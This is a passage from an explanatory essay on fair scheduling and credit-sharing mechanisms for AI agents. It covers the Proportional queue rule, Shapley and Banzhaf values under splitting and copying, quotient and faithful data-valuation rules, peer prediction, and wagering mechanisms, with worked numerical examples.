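Merging does not help either. If two owners with two-hour jobs compete with B, each expects to finish after 4.2 hours. If they merge their jobs, they expect the combined result after 5.7 hours.

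The rule makes total waiting longer than necessary, because long jobs sometimes run before shorter ones. For jobs of lengths *a* and *b*, the second runs before the first with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the first expects to wait *ab*/(*a* + *b*) for it. The second expects to wait equally long for the first. Their combined expected wait is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is less than twice the length of the shorter job. If the shorter job ran first, their combined wait would equal its length. Adding up all the pairs shows that the total expected wait is at most twice the minimum. For A and B, the finishing times add up to about 10.4 hours on average, compared with 10 if the shorter job runs first.

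Moulin proved that only the Proportional rule has this guarantee among split-proof rules that fill the queue by the same kind of repeated draw. It is also the only one of these rules under which longer jobs always have longer expected delays.

The actual loss may never come close to a factor of two. The worst case that *Scheduling theory prevails against powerful selfish clients* found was slightly above 1.5. But some loss is unavoidable, because any rule that deters owners from splitting jobs or padding them with useless work must exceed the minimum by about 13% for some sets of jobs.

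Leaving the machine idle can reduce this loss. With jobs of one and two hours, the operator must run the longer job first at least a third of the time, or its owner will do better by splitting it into two one-hour jobs. This raises the expected sum of the finishing times by 1/12 over its minimum. If the operator pauses for 15 minutes before the last job whenever it receives three one-hour jobs, splitting becomes less attractive, so the longer job needs to go first only a sixth of the time and the loss falls to 1/24.

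Under the Proportional rule, splitting leaves the probability of every finishing time unchanged, so the rule's protection against splitting doesn't depend on Moulin's assumption about expected waits. Even an owner with a strict deadline gains nothing by splitting. Such an owner may still dislike the rule, however, because A, for example, has a 3/7 chance of finishing at hour 4 and can do nothing to make it certain.

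Jobs on a real machine arrive at different times. For this case, the 2017 paper has the operator give each new job a random number, drawn so that a job of length *t* gets a number no higher than *c* with probability *e*^(−*t*/*c*). The machine always works on the unfinished job with the lowest number. If an owner splits a job into pieces of lengths *t*₁ and *t*₂, the probability that both numbers are at most *c* is

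*e*^(−*t*₁/*c*) × *e*^(−*t*₂/*c*) = *e*^(−(*t*₁ + *t*₂)/*c*),

the same as for the whole job. The sum of finishing times is at most three times the minimum if the operator can pause jobs, and a variant that never pauses them is within six times.

Owners can still gain by submitting copies. If A submits its four-hour job twice and uses whichever result comes first, it expects to finish after about 5.2 hours instead of 5.7. If the machine runs both copies, B expects to finish after 6.4 hours instead of 4.7. A charge for machine time would discourage this, since A would pay for four extra hours to save about 28 minutes.

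### Scoring service without money

Organisations that pool their machines may not want to charge one another. *Non-monetary fair scheduling* (Skowron and Rzadca, 2013) studies such consortia when nobody knows how long a job will take until it ends. Its scheduler compares what each organisation has gained from the pool with what its presence has contributed to everyone's results. This comparison requires a measure of how useful a schedule has been to each organisation.

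Organisations can manipulate many natural measures. If the scheduler adds up the waiting time of every job, for example, an organisation can change its score by submitting the same work as more or fewer jobs. Skowron and Rzadca proved that only one measure gives no reason to split, merge or delay jobs, apart from versions of it multiplied by a constant or with a constant added. A measure can have this property if it scores each minute of processing separately and gives more points for earlier minutes. Cutting a job in two then leaves its minutes and their scores unchanged, and delaying it can only lower the score.

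Finding the fair schedule exactly is computationally hard, but Skowron and Rzadca's faster approximation came close to it in simulations. Fairness sacrifices limited capacity, because any scheduler that never leaves a machine idle while a job is waiting loses at most 25% of the best achievable use of the machines. But the model takes the list of organisations as given, so the result does not cover an organisation that registers as two.

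### When pieces can run at the same time

AI agents usually share clusters of many machines, where splitting a job can be useful as well as manipulative. If A is the only owner using two machines, it can split a four-hour job in half and finish in two hours without delaying anyone.

The Proportional rule is no longer split-proof when each job has to run on a single machine. With two machines, A's 4-hour job and B's 3-hour job can both start at once. If A splits its job in half, the queue has three jobs, and B's comes last with probability 3/7. In that case, A finishes at hour 2 and B at hour 5. Otherwise, A still finishes at hour 4 and B at hour 3. A's average finishing time falls from 4 hours to 3.1, while B's rises from 3 hours to 3.9.

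*Queueing and Scheduling Problems with Multiple Servers* (Banerjee and Trudeau, 2026) shows that the mathematics depends on how finely the operator can divide jobs. On two machines, a three-hour job takes 1.5 hours if perfectly divisible, two hours if made up of one-hour pieces, and three hours if indivisible.

If jobs are perfectly divisible, the cluster behaves like a single faster machine, and the earlier results still apply. The operator can spread each job across both machines and draw the order by the Proportional rule. A then expects to finish after 2.9 hours and B after 2.4, both sooner than if each had its own machine. Since the operator already splits every job, A has no reason to split its own.

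Much of the single-machine mathematics fails in the other two cases. On one machine, total delay is a sum over pairs of jobs, so owners could settle their payments in pairs. But when three owners with one-hour jobs share two machines, one job has to wait an hour, and that delay cannot be attributed to any pair because any two of the jobs could run together without delay.

A fairness guarantee also becomes uncertain with several machines. On one machine, Banerjee's second payment rule never makes a group of owners bear more cost than it would if everyone else went first. Banerjee and Trudeau show that the usual proof of this limit fails when there are several machines and jobs are indivisible. The costs can always be divided within the limit by having each owner bear the cost of its own wait, but the Shapley value may exceed the limit for some groups.

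These results concern the costs of waiting and do not rule out a split-proof method for clusters. The 2017 paper also left that question open, partly because it is unclear what such a method should forbid when splitting often helps. For now, the safest approach is probably to let the operator divide the work wherever possible. A batch of a thousand independent prompts can be divided almost perfectly, but extra machines do little to speed up a single long answer, because a language model generates each token from the ones before it.

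### Limits on requests and accounts

Many shared services limit how many requests an account can send per minute. An owner can get around such a limit by using more accounts. If the limit is 60 requests, five accounts can send 300. An owner with one account can instead combine several questions into one request, as Copilot customers could under per-request billing. Limiting each account's tokens or machine time removes the advantage of combining questions, but not the advantage of using more accounts.

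Queues that take turns between accounts have the same weakness. *Fair Queuing and Other Probabilistic Allocation Methods* includes alternating service for identical demands among the defining properties of fair queuing. If four owners always have work waiting and one of them opens two extra accounts, that owner gets half the machine instead of a quarter, as in the labelling example. Giving priority to short requests within each turn would also give owners a reason to split their work into smaller requests.

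An operator who cannot tell which accounts belong together could ignore accounts and give out tickets for machine time. The operator would need to know how long each job will run, but could ask the owner to declare a maximum and stop the job at that limit. An owner who declared too much would then get more tickets and a longer expected wait. On a cluster, this method protects against splitting only if the operator can spread each job across the machines.

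The Proportional rule sets the order of work but does not limit how much anyone submits. An owner who submits a thousand hours of jobs would eventually get all of them run. A flat price per machine-second would give owners a reason to submit less without rewarding splitting. A free allowance for each account would reward owners for opening extra accounts, as equal grants of computing credits do.

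## Sharing credit for a joint result

Joint work often has no separate units to pay for. Suppose agent A writes a program, agent B tests it, and the payer offers $120 for the finished result. The number of lines of code or tests is a poor measure of what either agent contributed.

The usual way to share credit is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Like Banerjee's payments for places in a queue, it averages over all the orders in which participants could join, and each participant receives the average of what it adds. Suppose A alone could produce something worth $20, B alone $40, and the two together $120. A adds $20 if it joins first and $120 − $40 = $80 if it joins second, so it receives $50. B adds $40 or $100 and receives $70. The payments add up to $120.

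For *n* participants, let *v*(*S*) be the value that a group *S* can produce. Participant *i* receives

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that excludes *i*. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of *S* have joined before *i*, and the second is what *i* then adds.

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties: the payments add up to the whole value, interchangeable participants earn the same, participants who never add anything earn nothing, and the payments for two separate results add up to the payments for both together. None of these properties depends on who owns the participants.

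### Credit within language-model teams

Developers who train teams of language models face the same problem, because a single score for the team's answer doesn't show which agent earned it. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each agent its Shapley value. To estimate what a team would achieve without an agent, the developer replays the recorded conversation up to that agent's first turn, then lets the remaining agents continue. The proposal is theoretical, and the number of groups to test doubles with each added agent, from eight with three agents (counting the empty group) to 1,024 with ten.

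SHARP, a training method described in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains one language model to play both a planner and the workers the planner assigns subtasks to. The team scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A worker's credit is the team's score minus the score after the developer masks out that worker's part. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, counting negative ones as zero. All agents also share a reward for a correct answer, and each earns another for valid tool calls.

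On four question-answering benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 32.6 on average. The best competing method, which gave every agent the same reward, scored 30.8, and a single trained agent scored 27.9. Some of the improvement may come from the reward for tool calls.

Unlike the Shapley value, SHARP's shortcut measures only what a worker adds after everyone else has joined. If two workers are both necessary, each gets a credit of 1, and splitting the same job among five necessary workers raises the total credit to 5. If either of two workers would have been enough, both get zero. But the planner's credit depends on an average, so it doesn't rise when the planner creates more necessary workers, and it falls when the planner adds idle ones. Designers of other methods could copy this use of an average.

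Agents with separate owners can also negotiate over Shapley values. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 point by pulling a lever so that another can leave a room and gain 10. Neither gains anything alone, so the Shapley value gives each half of the net 9 points, and the agent that leaves pays the lever-puller 5.5 points. For longer tasks, the paper's printed formula uses what an agent adds to the full team in every term. In this example, that formula would credit each agent with 9 points, and they would have to bargain over the difference between the 18 points credited and the 9 available.

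All three methods take the list of agents as given. This is reasonable when a developer sets up the whole team, but not when owners can bring as many of their own agents as they like.

### How splitting and copying raise a Shapley share

Suppose the $120 result requires both A and B, and neither can produce anything of value alone. Each is equally likely to join second and add the full $120, so each receives $60. If A's owner now presents A as two agents that each do a necessary part of its work, the result requires three agents. Each is equally likely to join last, so each receives $40, and A's owner receives $80, which is 2/3 of the total instead of 1/2.

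If either agent can produce the result alone, A's owner can make the same gain by copying A. Whichever agent joins first now adds $120, and the other adds nothing. If A's owner submits a copy of A, each of the three agents is equally likely to join first, so A's owner again collects $80. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) describe this case for two sellers with identical data in *A Marketplace for Data*.

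The owner has to choose the right manipulation, because the other one backfires. Starting from $60, A's owner would earn:

| | A splits into two necessary parts | A adds a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B are needed | $80 | $40 |
| Either A or B is enough | $40 | $80 |

When a result needs both A and B, adding a copy of A makes A replaceable but leaves B indispensable. B then completes the result in every joining order except those where it joins first, so it receives $80 of the $120. An owner that already has a spare copy of A would therefore gain by hiding it. Separate owners can gain by merging for the same reason. If two owners each have a helper that could work with B, they earn $20 apiece, but they earn $60 between them if they present the helpers as one agent.

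The Shapley value can give credit to an agent that duplicates another's work, because it counts the orders in which the copy joins first as well as those in which the original does. In the example where either agent is enough, the copy earns $40. Yang and colleagues argue that such an agent receives almost no credit, but their argument would hold if the copy always joined after the original.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give a general formula for splitting. If all *n* owners are necessary and one of them splits into *k* necessary parts, its share rises from 1/*n* to *k*/(*n* + *k* − 1). The split gain, as a ratio, is

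*nk*/(*n* + *k* − 1).

With two owners, this is 4/3 for two parts and 5/3 for five, and it stays below 2 however many parts there are. With many owners it approaches *k*, because most of the extra identities' money comes from the other owners. The same formula applies to copies when any one owner is enough, since a participant is as likely to join first as last.

Even a small charge per identity limits how many identities an owner will create. If two owners share $120 and each extra identity costs $1, the tenth identity brings in $1.09 and the eleventh only 91 cents, so an owner would stop at ten. That owner would still keep about $100 after paying the charges.

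Real contributions usually overlap in part. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that when returns diminish, as in the cases where VCG is safe from false names, copying a contribution never lowers its owner's total Shapley payment. As copies are added, the total approaches what the contribution would be worth alone. Suppose a dataset is worth $30 alone, adds $20 to either of two others, and adds $10 when both are present. Its owner earns $20 without copying, $23.33 with one copy and $25 with two, and never more than $30 however many copies are added.

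### Budget balance and anonymous owners

Burnat and Davidson proved that no rule can pay every reported identity its exact Shapley value and also be false-name-proof, even if every group's work is worth either the full amount or nothing. Their proof is the example in which A splits into two necessary parts. Because requiring exact Shapley payments already fixes what everyone earns, the theorem leaves open whether some other way of dividing the whole sum would be false-name-proof.

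Agarwal and colleagues proved that if the payer cannot tell which identities belong to which owner, no rule can both distribute the whole sum and prevent owners from gaining by copying. Suppose two owners submit identical data. The payer has no basis for treating them differently, so each receives half. If one owner submits the data again under a second identity, the payer has to pay a third for each of the three identical submissions, and that owner collects two thirds.

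The payer must therefore either keep some of the money or learn more about where the submissions came from.

### Rules that keep some of the money

The Banzhaf value, first used to measure voting power, also averages what a participant adds, but it gives every group of other participants equal weight, which is the same as assuming that each of them takes part with probability 1/2. If a $120 result needs both A and B, B is present half the time, so A receives $60. If A splits into two necessary parts, each part adds value only when the other part and B are both present, which has probability 1/4. Each part therefore receives $30, and A's owner still receives $60 in total. With three parts, each receives $15, for a total of $45. The split gain for *k* parts in this two-owner example is *k*/2ᵏ⁻¹, which is 1 for two parts, 3/4 for three and 1/2 for four.

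Under the Banzhaf value, this protection means giving up budget balance. Ten indispensable owners would receive 23 cents each, the same as under the safe rule for paying by headcount. In other cases, the payments total too much. If any two of three owners are enough, each makes the difference half the time, and the payer owes $180 for a $120 result. Scaling the payments to total $120 makes splitting profitable again. After A splits in two, three equally necessary identities receive $40 each, just as under the Shapley value.

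The unscaled Banzhaf value does not deter every split either. Suppose A's owner divides its work into three parts, any two of which are enough when combined with B's work. A part makes the difference if B and exactly one of the other two parts are present, which has probability 1/4. The three parts together collect $90, while A would collect $60 as a single agent. An agent could create such a split by building some redundancy into its work.

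The guarantee is firmer for exact copies with diminishing returns, where Han and colleagues proved that no number of copies raises the owner's total Banzhaf payment. If the dataset is worth $30 on its own, the owner would earn $20 with no copies or one, $15 with two and $10 with three. They also designed a "Robust Shapley value", which gives less weight to what participants add to small groups, because copies earn most of their credit there. Its payments never add up to more than the total value.

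Agarwal and colleagues keep the ordinary Shapley value but multiply each payment by a penalty that depends on how similar the submission is to all the others. For the penalty to deter copying, one identical submission must cut the payment at least in half. Suppose two owners have identical data, either dataset is enough for the $120 result, and A then submits a second copy:

| Rule | A's total | B's payment | Payer's total |
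|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $60 → $80 | $60 → $40 | $120 → $120 |
| Banzhaf, unscaled | $60 → $60 | $60 → $30 | $120 → $90 |
| Robust Shapley | $60 → $40 | $60 → $20 | $120 → $60 |
| Shapley with halving penalty | $30 → $20 | $30 → $10 | $60 → $30 |
| Value added last, as in SHARP | $0 → $0 | $0 → $0 | $0 → $0 |

B loses money under every rule that pays anything. Under the Banzhaf value, A can halve B's payment at no cost to itself, as it can under the safe headcount rule. The halving penalty also hurts honest owners whose data happen to resemble other people's. A dataset with a similarity of 0.5 to each of ten others receives only 1/32 of its Shapley value.

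A payer could instead change how it measures the value of a group's work. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tests this with two sellers. One has data on the digits 0 and 8, and the other has data on 2 and 8 and submits up to four extra copies of it. When the Shapley calculation measured value by the resulting model's accuracy, the copier's total rose with each copy and the honest seller's fell. With a measure designed to resist copying, the two sellers' totals stayed equal.

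Owners may alter their copies to avoid detection, which is easy to do with a language model. Han and colleagues showed that small alterations gain the owner little. If an altered copy adds at most *ε* to the value of a group that already contains another version, *k* altered copies earn at most (*k* + 1)*ε* more than *k* exact ones.

### Paying for skills or data points

In 2005, Yokoo, Conitzer, Ohta and two co-authors studied the use of false names in joint work. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) points out that analysing such manipulation requires more than knowing what each group of participants can achieve. The payer would also need to know what part of a participant could achieve, because an owner might submit that part under a separate name.

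Yokoo and his co-authors therefore assigned values to sets of skills instead of sets of names. They started from the core, the set of ways to divide a joint value so that no group could do better by leaving. Their anonymity-proof core adds protection against owners who split their skills across several names or hide some skills. Ohta and colleagues later developed an anonymity-proof Shapley value, which is easier to compute.

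The simplest version of this approach calculates the ordinary Shapley value of each skill and pays owners for the skills they declare, so using more names doesn't change an owner's total payment. But an owner with two interchangeable skills can still gain by hiding one, as with the spare helper earlier. *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009) gives such an example for recommendations made up of separate arguments, and uses the anonymity-proof Shapley value to remove the incentive. Its model assumes that each argument belongs to only one recommender, which rules out copying.

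Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, apply a similar idea to training data. Markets often calculate one Shapley value for each seller's whole dataset, and sellers can exploit this by dividing their data among subsidiaries, which Lee and colleagues call a shell-company attack. Suppose *s* interchangeable data points are worth 60√*s* dollars, and two sellers have two points each. Each seller receives $60. If one registers each of its points under a different name, its total rises to $65.36 and the other's falls to $54.64.

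Lee and colleagues proved that this attack pays on average whenever the expected value *U*(*s*) of *s* data points satisfies

*U*(*s* + 3) − 3*U*(*s* + 2) + 3*U*(*s* + 1) − *U*(*s*) > 0.

In a market with diminishing returns, this means that each additional data point adds less value than the one before, but the drop gets smaller each time. Machine-learning models often improve in roughly this way as they get more data of the same kind.

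They propose calculating a Shapley value for every data point and paying each seller the sum of its points' values. They call a rule faithful if a seller's payment does not depend on how the other sellers group their data. Only this rule satisfies both faithfulness and group versions of the four Shapley properties. If every point has its own seller, each seller must receive its point's Shapley value. If one seller then combines several points, faithfulness keeps everyone else's payment the same, so budget balance leaves that seller with exactly the sum of those points' Shapley values.

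Lee and colleagues tested both rules on royalties for generated images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 30 logos from each of four brands, then split the Google set and the Sprite set into groups of 20 and 10. Under the group-based rule, the two brands' royalties rose substantially, and both earned more than Vodafone even for images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". Under the faithful rule, the shares remained stable.

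The faithful rule distributes the whole sum, but it works only if owners cannot change the number of units. Agents' work has no natural data points. If the payer treats A's program as two necessary modules and B's testing as one, A's owner receives $80 no matter how many names it uses, but it would gain by making more modules. Copying data points also creates new units. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before calculating the payments, but say that a general defense against both copying and shell companies remains an open problem.

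### Grouping copies before valuing them

Burnat and Davidson build the removal of duplicates into the payment rule. Their quotient mechanism has five steps:

1. The payer chooses a unit, such as an image or a document, and links any two units that appear to be versions of the same thing. The evidence may be matching files, similar content, licences or records of origin.
2. It puts all units connected by a chain of links into one cluster.
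3. It replaces each cluster with a representative, for example by keeping a single copy. Alternatively, it can keep every version but limit their total influence on the model.
4. It calculates a Shapley or Banzhaf value for each cluster, by testing how well a model performs when trained on the representatives of different sets of clusters.
5. It divides each cluster's payment among the identities that submitted units in it.

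Suppose A and B find different solutions to a problem, and either solution is enough. If A's owner submits A's solution twice, both copies fall into one cluster and B's solution forms another. Each cluster earns $60, so A's owner gains nothing from the duplicate.

The last step causes trouble when a cluster contains work from several owners. If A and B submitted identical solutions, all three submissions form one cluster worth $120. Dividing it equally among identities would give A's owner $80, as before. The payer could instead divide it by the number of distinct units from each identity, but would then need a fixed rule for crediting a unit that several identities claim. The submissions don't show whether two accounts with identical work belong to one owner or to two who happened to do the same work.

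Burnat and Davidson proved that splitting or copying leaves an owner's payment unchanged if two conditions hold. The manipulation must not change the clusters or their representatives, and in every cluster, the owner's identities together must receive the same share as the owner would with one identity.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the split gain in dollars is at most

*A* + *L* + *D* + 2*Kη*.

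- *A* is allocation leakage, the extra share that the owner's identities obtain within clusters that existed before the manipulation.
- *L* is the value of escaped clusters, which the payer mistakes for new work.
- *D* is the total change in the values of the owner's original clusters.
- *Kη* is the number of clusters after the manipulation times the largest error in estimating a cluster's value.

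The bound applies when the payer can match each of the owner's original clusters to a separate cluster after the manipulation, so it doesn't cover attacks that merge several of the owner's clusters into one. The payer also can't calculate most of the bound's terms in advance, because they depend on what the owner would have submitted honestly. The bound is more useful in simulations, for finding which part of a system an owner can exploit.

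### Tests on simulated data markets

Burnat and Davidson tested the mechanism in a simulated market where eight providers supplied 60 examples each to train a simple classifier. One provider manipulated its submissions. The figures are ratios of its total payment to what it would have earned honestly, averaged over 50 runs:

| Manipulation | Shapley value of each identity | Clusters based on records of origin | Clusters based on true ownership |
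|---|---|---|---|
| Different examples under three identities | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies under extra identities | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Altered copies under extra identities | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Grouping examples by similar content gave the same results as grouping them by recorded origin. Both methods eliminated the gain from copying, but neither helped when the provider divided its examples among three accounts, because the accounts had no overlap. Only knowing who owned the accounts solved that problem, and the payer needs other evidence, such as linked accounts or identity checks, to find out.

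Splitting multiplied the provider's payment by 1.60. This is well below the factor of 2.4 that the formula gives for eight indispensable owners and three identities, because the providers' examples partly substituted for one another. Under the unscaled Banzhaf value, the same split reduced the provider's payment to 0.93 times the honest amount.

Grouping can also be worse than not grouping. In another test, Burnat and Davidson started with perfect information about altered copies and introduced errors. Removing 40% of the correct links raised the gain only to 1.13. Linking unrelated pairs from different providers 40% of the time, and dividing each cluster's credit equally among identities, raised the gain to 2.46, compared with 1.71 for the ordinary Shapley value. Even a 20% rate of wrong links left the payer worse off than with no grouping. Wrongly merged clusters contain other providers'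 work, and equal division gives a provider with extra accounts a larger share of the credit for it.

Dividing clusters by distinct units reduced the damage, lowering the gain from 1.80 to 1.38 with wrong links at 20%. This worked well partly because each unit in the simulation had a clear owner, which may not be true in a real market.

A payer that groups units by similarity must also choose how similar two units have to be. The experiments represented images and texts as lists of numbers and compared them on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain. On news articles, thresholds of 0.90 and below worked, but at 0.95 and above the gain was 1.78, slightly more than the 1.72 under the ordinary Shapley value. The same small alteration left image copies with a similarity of 0.9998 to the original but reduced the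 similarity of text copies to about 0.92, so the stricter thresholds missed them. Lower thresholds can put honest providers into one giant cluster, because chains of moderately similar examples connect them.

Burnat and Davidson propose estimating a safe range of thresholds from a sample of the data before the market opens. They tested the method on STL-10, an image collection they had not used to develop it, and it predicted that thresholds of 0.78 or higher would be safe. The gain from copying was 1.70 at a threshold of 0.75 and disappeared at 0.80. But copying brought no gain on STL-10 under the ordinary Shapley value either, and thresholds of 0.65 or lower doubled the copier's payment. The test therefore supports the method for avoiding harmful grouping, but provides little evidence on whether grouping was needed.

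A payer could combine the mechanism with the faithful rule of Lee and colleagues by first grouping the copies and then paying each owner the sum of its clusters' Shapley values. This would deter both copying and the use of shell companies if the clusters are accurate and each has one owner. However, it would take a lot of computation when most units are unique. One test, with eight providers of 100 news articles each, took more than two hours even with a simple classifier.

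### Applying the results to agents' joint work

These experiments concern data sellers, and similarity is probably a worse guide to joint work by agents. Two nearly identical images teach a model almost the same thing, but two nearly identical programs may differ in the one line that makes the second work. Grouping them would treat a decisive correction as a copy. (Copies among independent answers to one question raise separate problems, because agreement can itself be informative.)

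A payer that controls who joins a team can prevent much of this gaming by fixing the roles before work begins, assigning each to a known owner, and calculating Shapley values for owners instead of agents. An owner's share then stays the same however many sub-agents it uses. Owners can still merge, so the payer should be wary when two owners who could fill the same role offer to work as one.

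## Paying for answers, forecasts and entries that may be copies

Agents often work separately on the same task, and each submits a complete answer. The payer must then decide what each answer is worth instead of dividing payment for a joint result. It can pay for agreement with the other answers, for accuracy once the truth is known, or for the best entry. An agent's owner can exploit any of these rules by submitting more answers.

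### Paying reviewers who agree

Suppose a payer wants to know which programs contain a security fault and cannot check for itself. It shows each program to two reviewers and pays each $1 if their reports match. An owner who controls both reviewers can have them report "no fault" every time and collect $2 per program without reading any code.

Paying reviewers when their answers match can fail even when the reviewers have separate owners. Suppose 10% of programs are faulty and each reviewer judges correctly 80% of the time. Because false alarms are common, a reviewer who finds a fault should expect the other to find one only 38% of the time. "No fault" is more likely to match, so the reviewer reports that instead.

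Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a remedy called peer prediction in 2005. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarises it, the method rewards a report by how well it predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. Here the payer would treat "fault" as a forecast that the other reviewer has a 38% chance of reporting a fault, and "no fault" as a forecast of 22%. It would then pay $1 minus the square of the forecast's error. On average this payment is highest when the forecast matches what the reviewer believes, so a reviewer does best by reporting honestly if the other does too. The payer does not need to know which programs were faulty, but everyone must start from the same 10% and 80% figures.

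The method also assumes that the reports are related only because both reviewers looked at the same program. In the example, honest reviewers earn 81 cents each on average. Two reviewers who always say "no fault" earn 95 cents each, because the 22% forecast then misses by only 22 points. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) note in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that the original method often has dishonest equilibria that pay more than honesty. Separate reviewers would have to arrive at the same one, but an owner with two identities can choose it for both.

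The owner could evade a penalty on reviewers who never change their answer by tossing a coin for each program and having both identities report the result. Their reports would then vary but still match. Collusion is especially hard to deter when the colluders share their observations as well as their money, as one owner's identities do. *It Takes Two* (2024) describes several difficulties in designing peer prediction for that case.

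Adding reviewers helps only while most of them are independent. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) reports that payments can sometimes make honesty a dominant strategy if fewer than half of the reviewers collude, but that deterring collusion by more than a third of them becomes exponentially expensive. An owner facing ten honest reviewers needs only six identities to make up more than a third of the group. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, but its theorems cover only one deceptive participant at a time, and it leaves collusion to further research.

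Agents with separate owners may also agree because they run on similar models. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often give the same wrong answer, and more accurate models do so more often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four got six of them wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. A payer can protect itself by mixing in programs whose faults it already knows and basing part of the payment on the answers about those programs.

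### What agreement is worth as evidence

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* asks how much a further report should change anyone's mind. It calls a report *Z* an epistemic Sybil if

*I*(*Θ*; *Z* | *R*) = 0,

which means that *Z* carries no information about the truth *Θ* beyond what the existing reports *R* already contain. The definition does not mention owners, since an honest agent that summarises someone else's report can produce an epistemic Sybil too.

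The reports alone cannot show whether this has happened. Suppose a program is as likely to be faulty as not, and two reports that are each right 70% of the time both say it is faulty. If one report is a copy of the other, the chance of a fault is 70%. If the agents examined the program independently, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%.

Because the payer sees the same two reports in both cases, any probability it chooses will be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of the cases. Better software for comparing texts cannot reduce that minimum error.

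The paper tests the practical consequences with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. Agents read memos about invented companies and estimated each company's revenue. Combining the estimates as if they were independent produced "95%" intervals that contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one estimate, but 26% with 32 estimates based on the same memo. With 16 estimates based on 16 different memos, the intervals worked about as well as intended.

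Additional reports on the same memo added little information. If every pair of reports has a correlation of *ρ*, then *m* reports contain as much information as *m*/(1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)) independent ones. The paper's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.81. It was this high because the reports shared the memo's error and the agents also tended to misread the memo in the same way. The 32 reports were therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, but a payer with a flat price per report would have paid for all 32.

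Another test examined software that groups reports by how similar their explanations are. Rewording the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while raising the number of memos from one to four changed it by only 0.04. The rewording was deliberately artificial, and the experiments used one model and one kind of document, so other software may do better in other settings.

The paper proposes recording the sources behind each report and combining that record with an estimate of how strongly reports from a common source depend on one another. Such a record can reveal a shared source but cannot rule out a hidden one. The experiments involved no payments, and the paper leaves open how to get owners to disclose sources honestly. If reports based on separate evidence earn more, an owner gains by hiding that its agents all read the same thing. A payer might do better to supply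 the evidence, giving each agent a different document, but would still have to check that the agents read them.

### Giving near-copies less weight

A payer without records of sources can still reduce the weight of answers that look alike. The similarity groups in the data-market experiments depended heavily on one threshold. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, avoid choosing one by averaging over many. In the simplest version of their method, the payer does the following:

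1. It picks a distance and links every pair of answers that are at least that close.
2. It puts answers with exactly the same links, counting each answer as linked to itself, into one group.
3. It gives every group the same weight and divides that weight equally within the group.
4. It repeats this for all distances up to a limit and averages the results.

Near-copies fall into the same group at most distances, so they mostly share one weight. Berriaud and colleagues prove that the total weight of a set of near-copies stays within a limit that depends on how different they are from one another, however many there are. In a small simulation, an attacker added 20 variants of a post to a feed of 26. The attacker's posts took up nearly half the feed with equal weights, but only about as much as a few independent posts with the new weights.

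The feed also contained six similar posts from independent users, and these lost weight too. Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge that any protection against redundancy will reduce the weight of independent posts when honest and coordinated agreement look the same. They designed the weights for news feeds and leave judging quality to a separate ranking step.

Using the weights directly as payments for factual answers could reward wrong answers more than right ones. Suppose nine independent agents answer a question correctly and a tenth gives a very different, wrong answer. The payer would give the tenth agent $60 of a $120 pool and each of the others $6.67. The method makes more sense for tasks where variety is valuable, such as proposing product names or finding new ways to break a program.

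### Staking money on forecasts

With forecasts, the payer eventually learns the truth and can pay for accuracy. But if it pays up to $1 per forecast, ten copies of a good forecast earn ten times as much as one. *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) solved this by tying rewards to the amount of money wagered instead of the number of forecasts.

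Each agent submits a probability *p* and a stake *m*. After the event, the payer gives each forecast a score *s* between 0 and 1, for example 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. With this score, a forecaster does best on average by stating its true belief. The agent then wins

*m*(*s* − *s̄*),

where *s̄* is the average score of all agents, weighted by their stakes. A negative result is a loss. Gains and losses add up to zero, and nobody can lose more than their stake.

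Suppose A stakes $10 on a forecast of 80%, B stakes $30 on 40%, and the event happens. A scores 0.96 and B scores 0.64, so the average weighted by stake is 0.72. A wins $10 × (0.96 − 0.72) = $2.40, and B loses the same amount. If A splits its stake into $4 and $6 under two identities, the weighted average is still 0.72. The identities win $0.96 and $1.44, which add up to $2.40.

The same holds for any division of the stake if the forecasts are identical, because *s̄* depends only on how much money stands behind each score. An owner might instead try different forecasts under different names. Let *M* be the sum of everyone's stakes, *T* the sum of the other agents' stakes times their scores, and *m*ⱼ and *s*ⱼ the stakes and scores of the owner's identities. If the owner stakes *m* in total, it wins

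(1 − *m*/*M*) Σ *m*ⱼ*s*ⱼ − *mT*/*M*.

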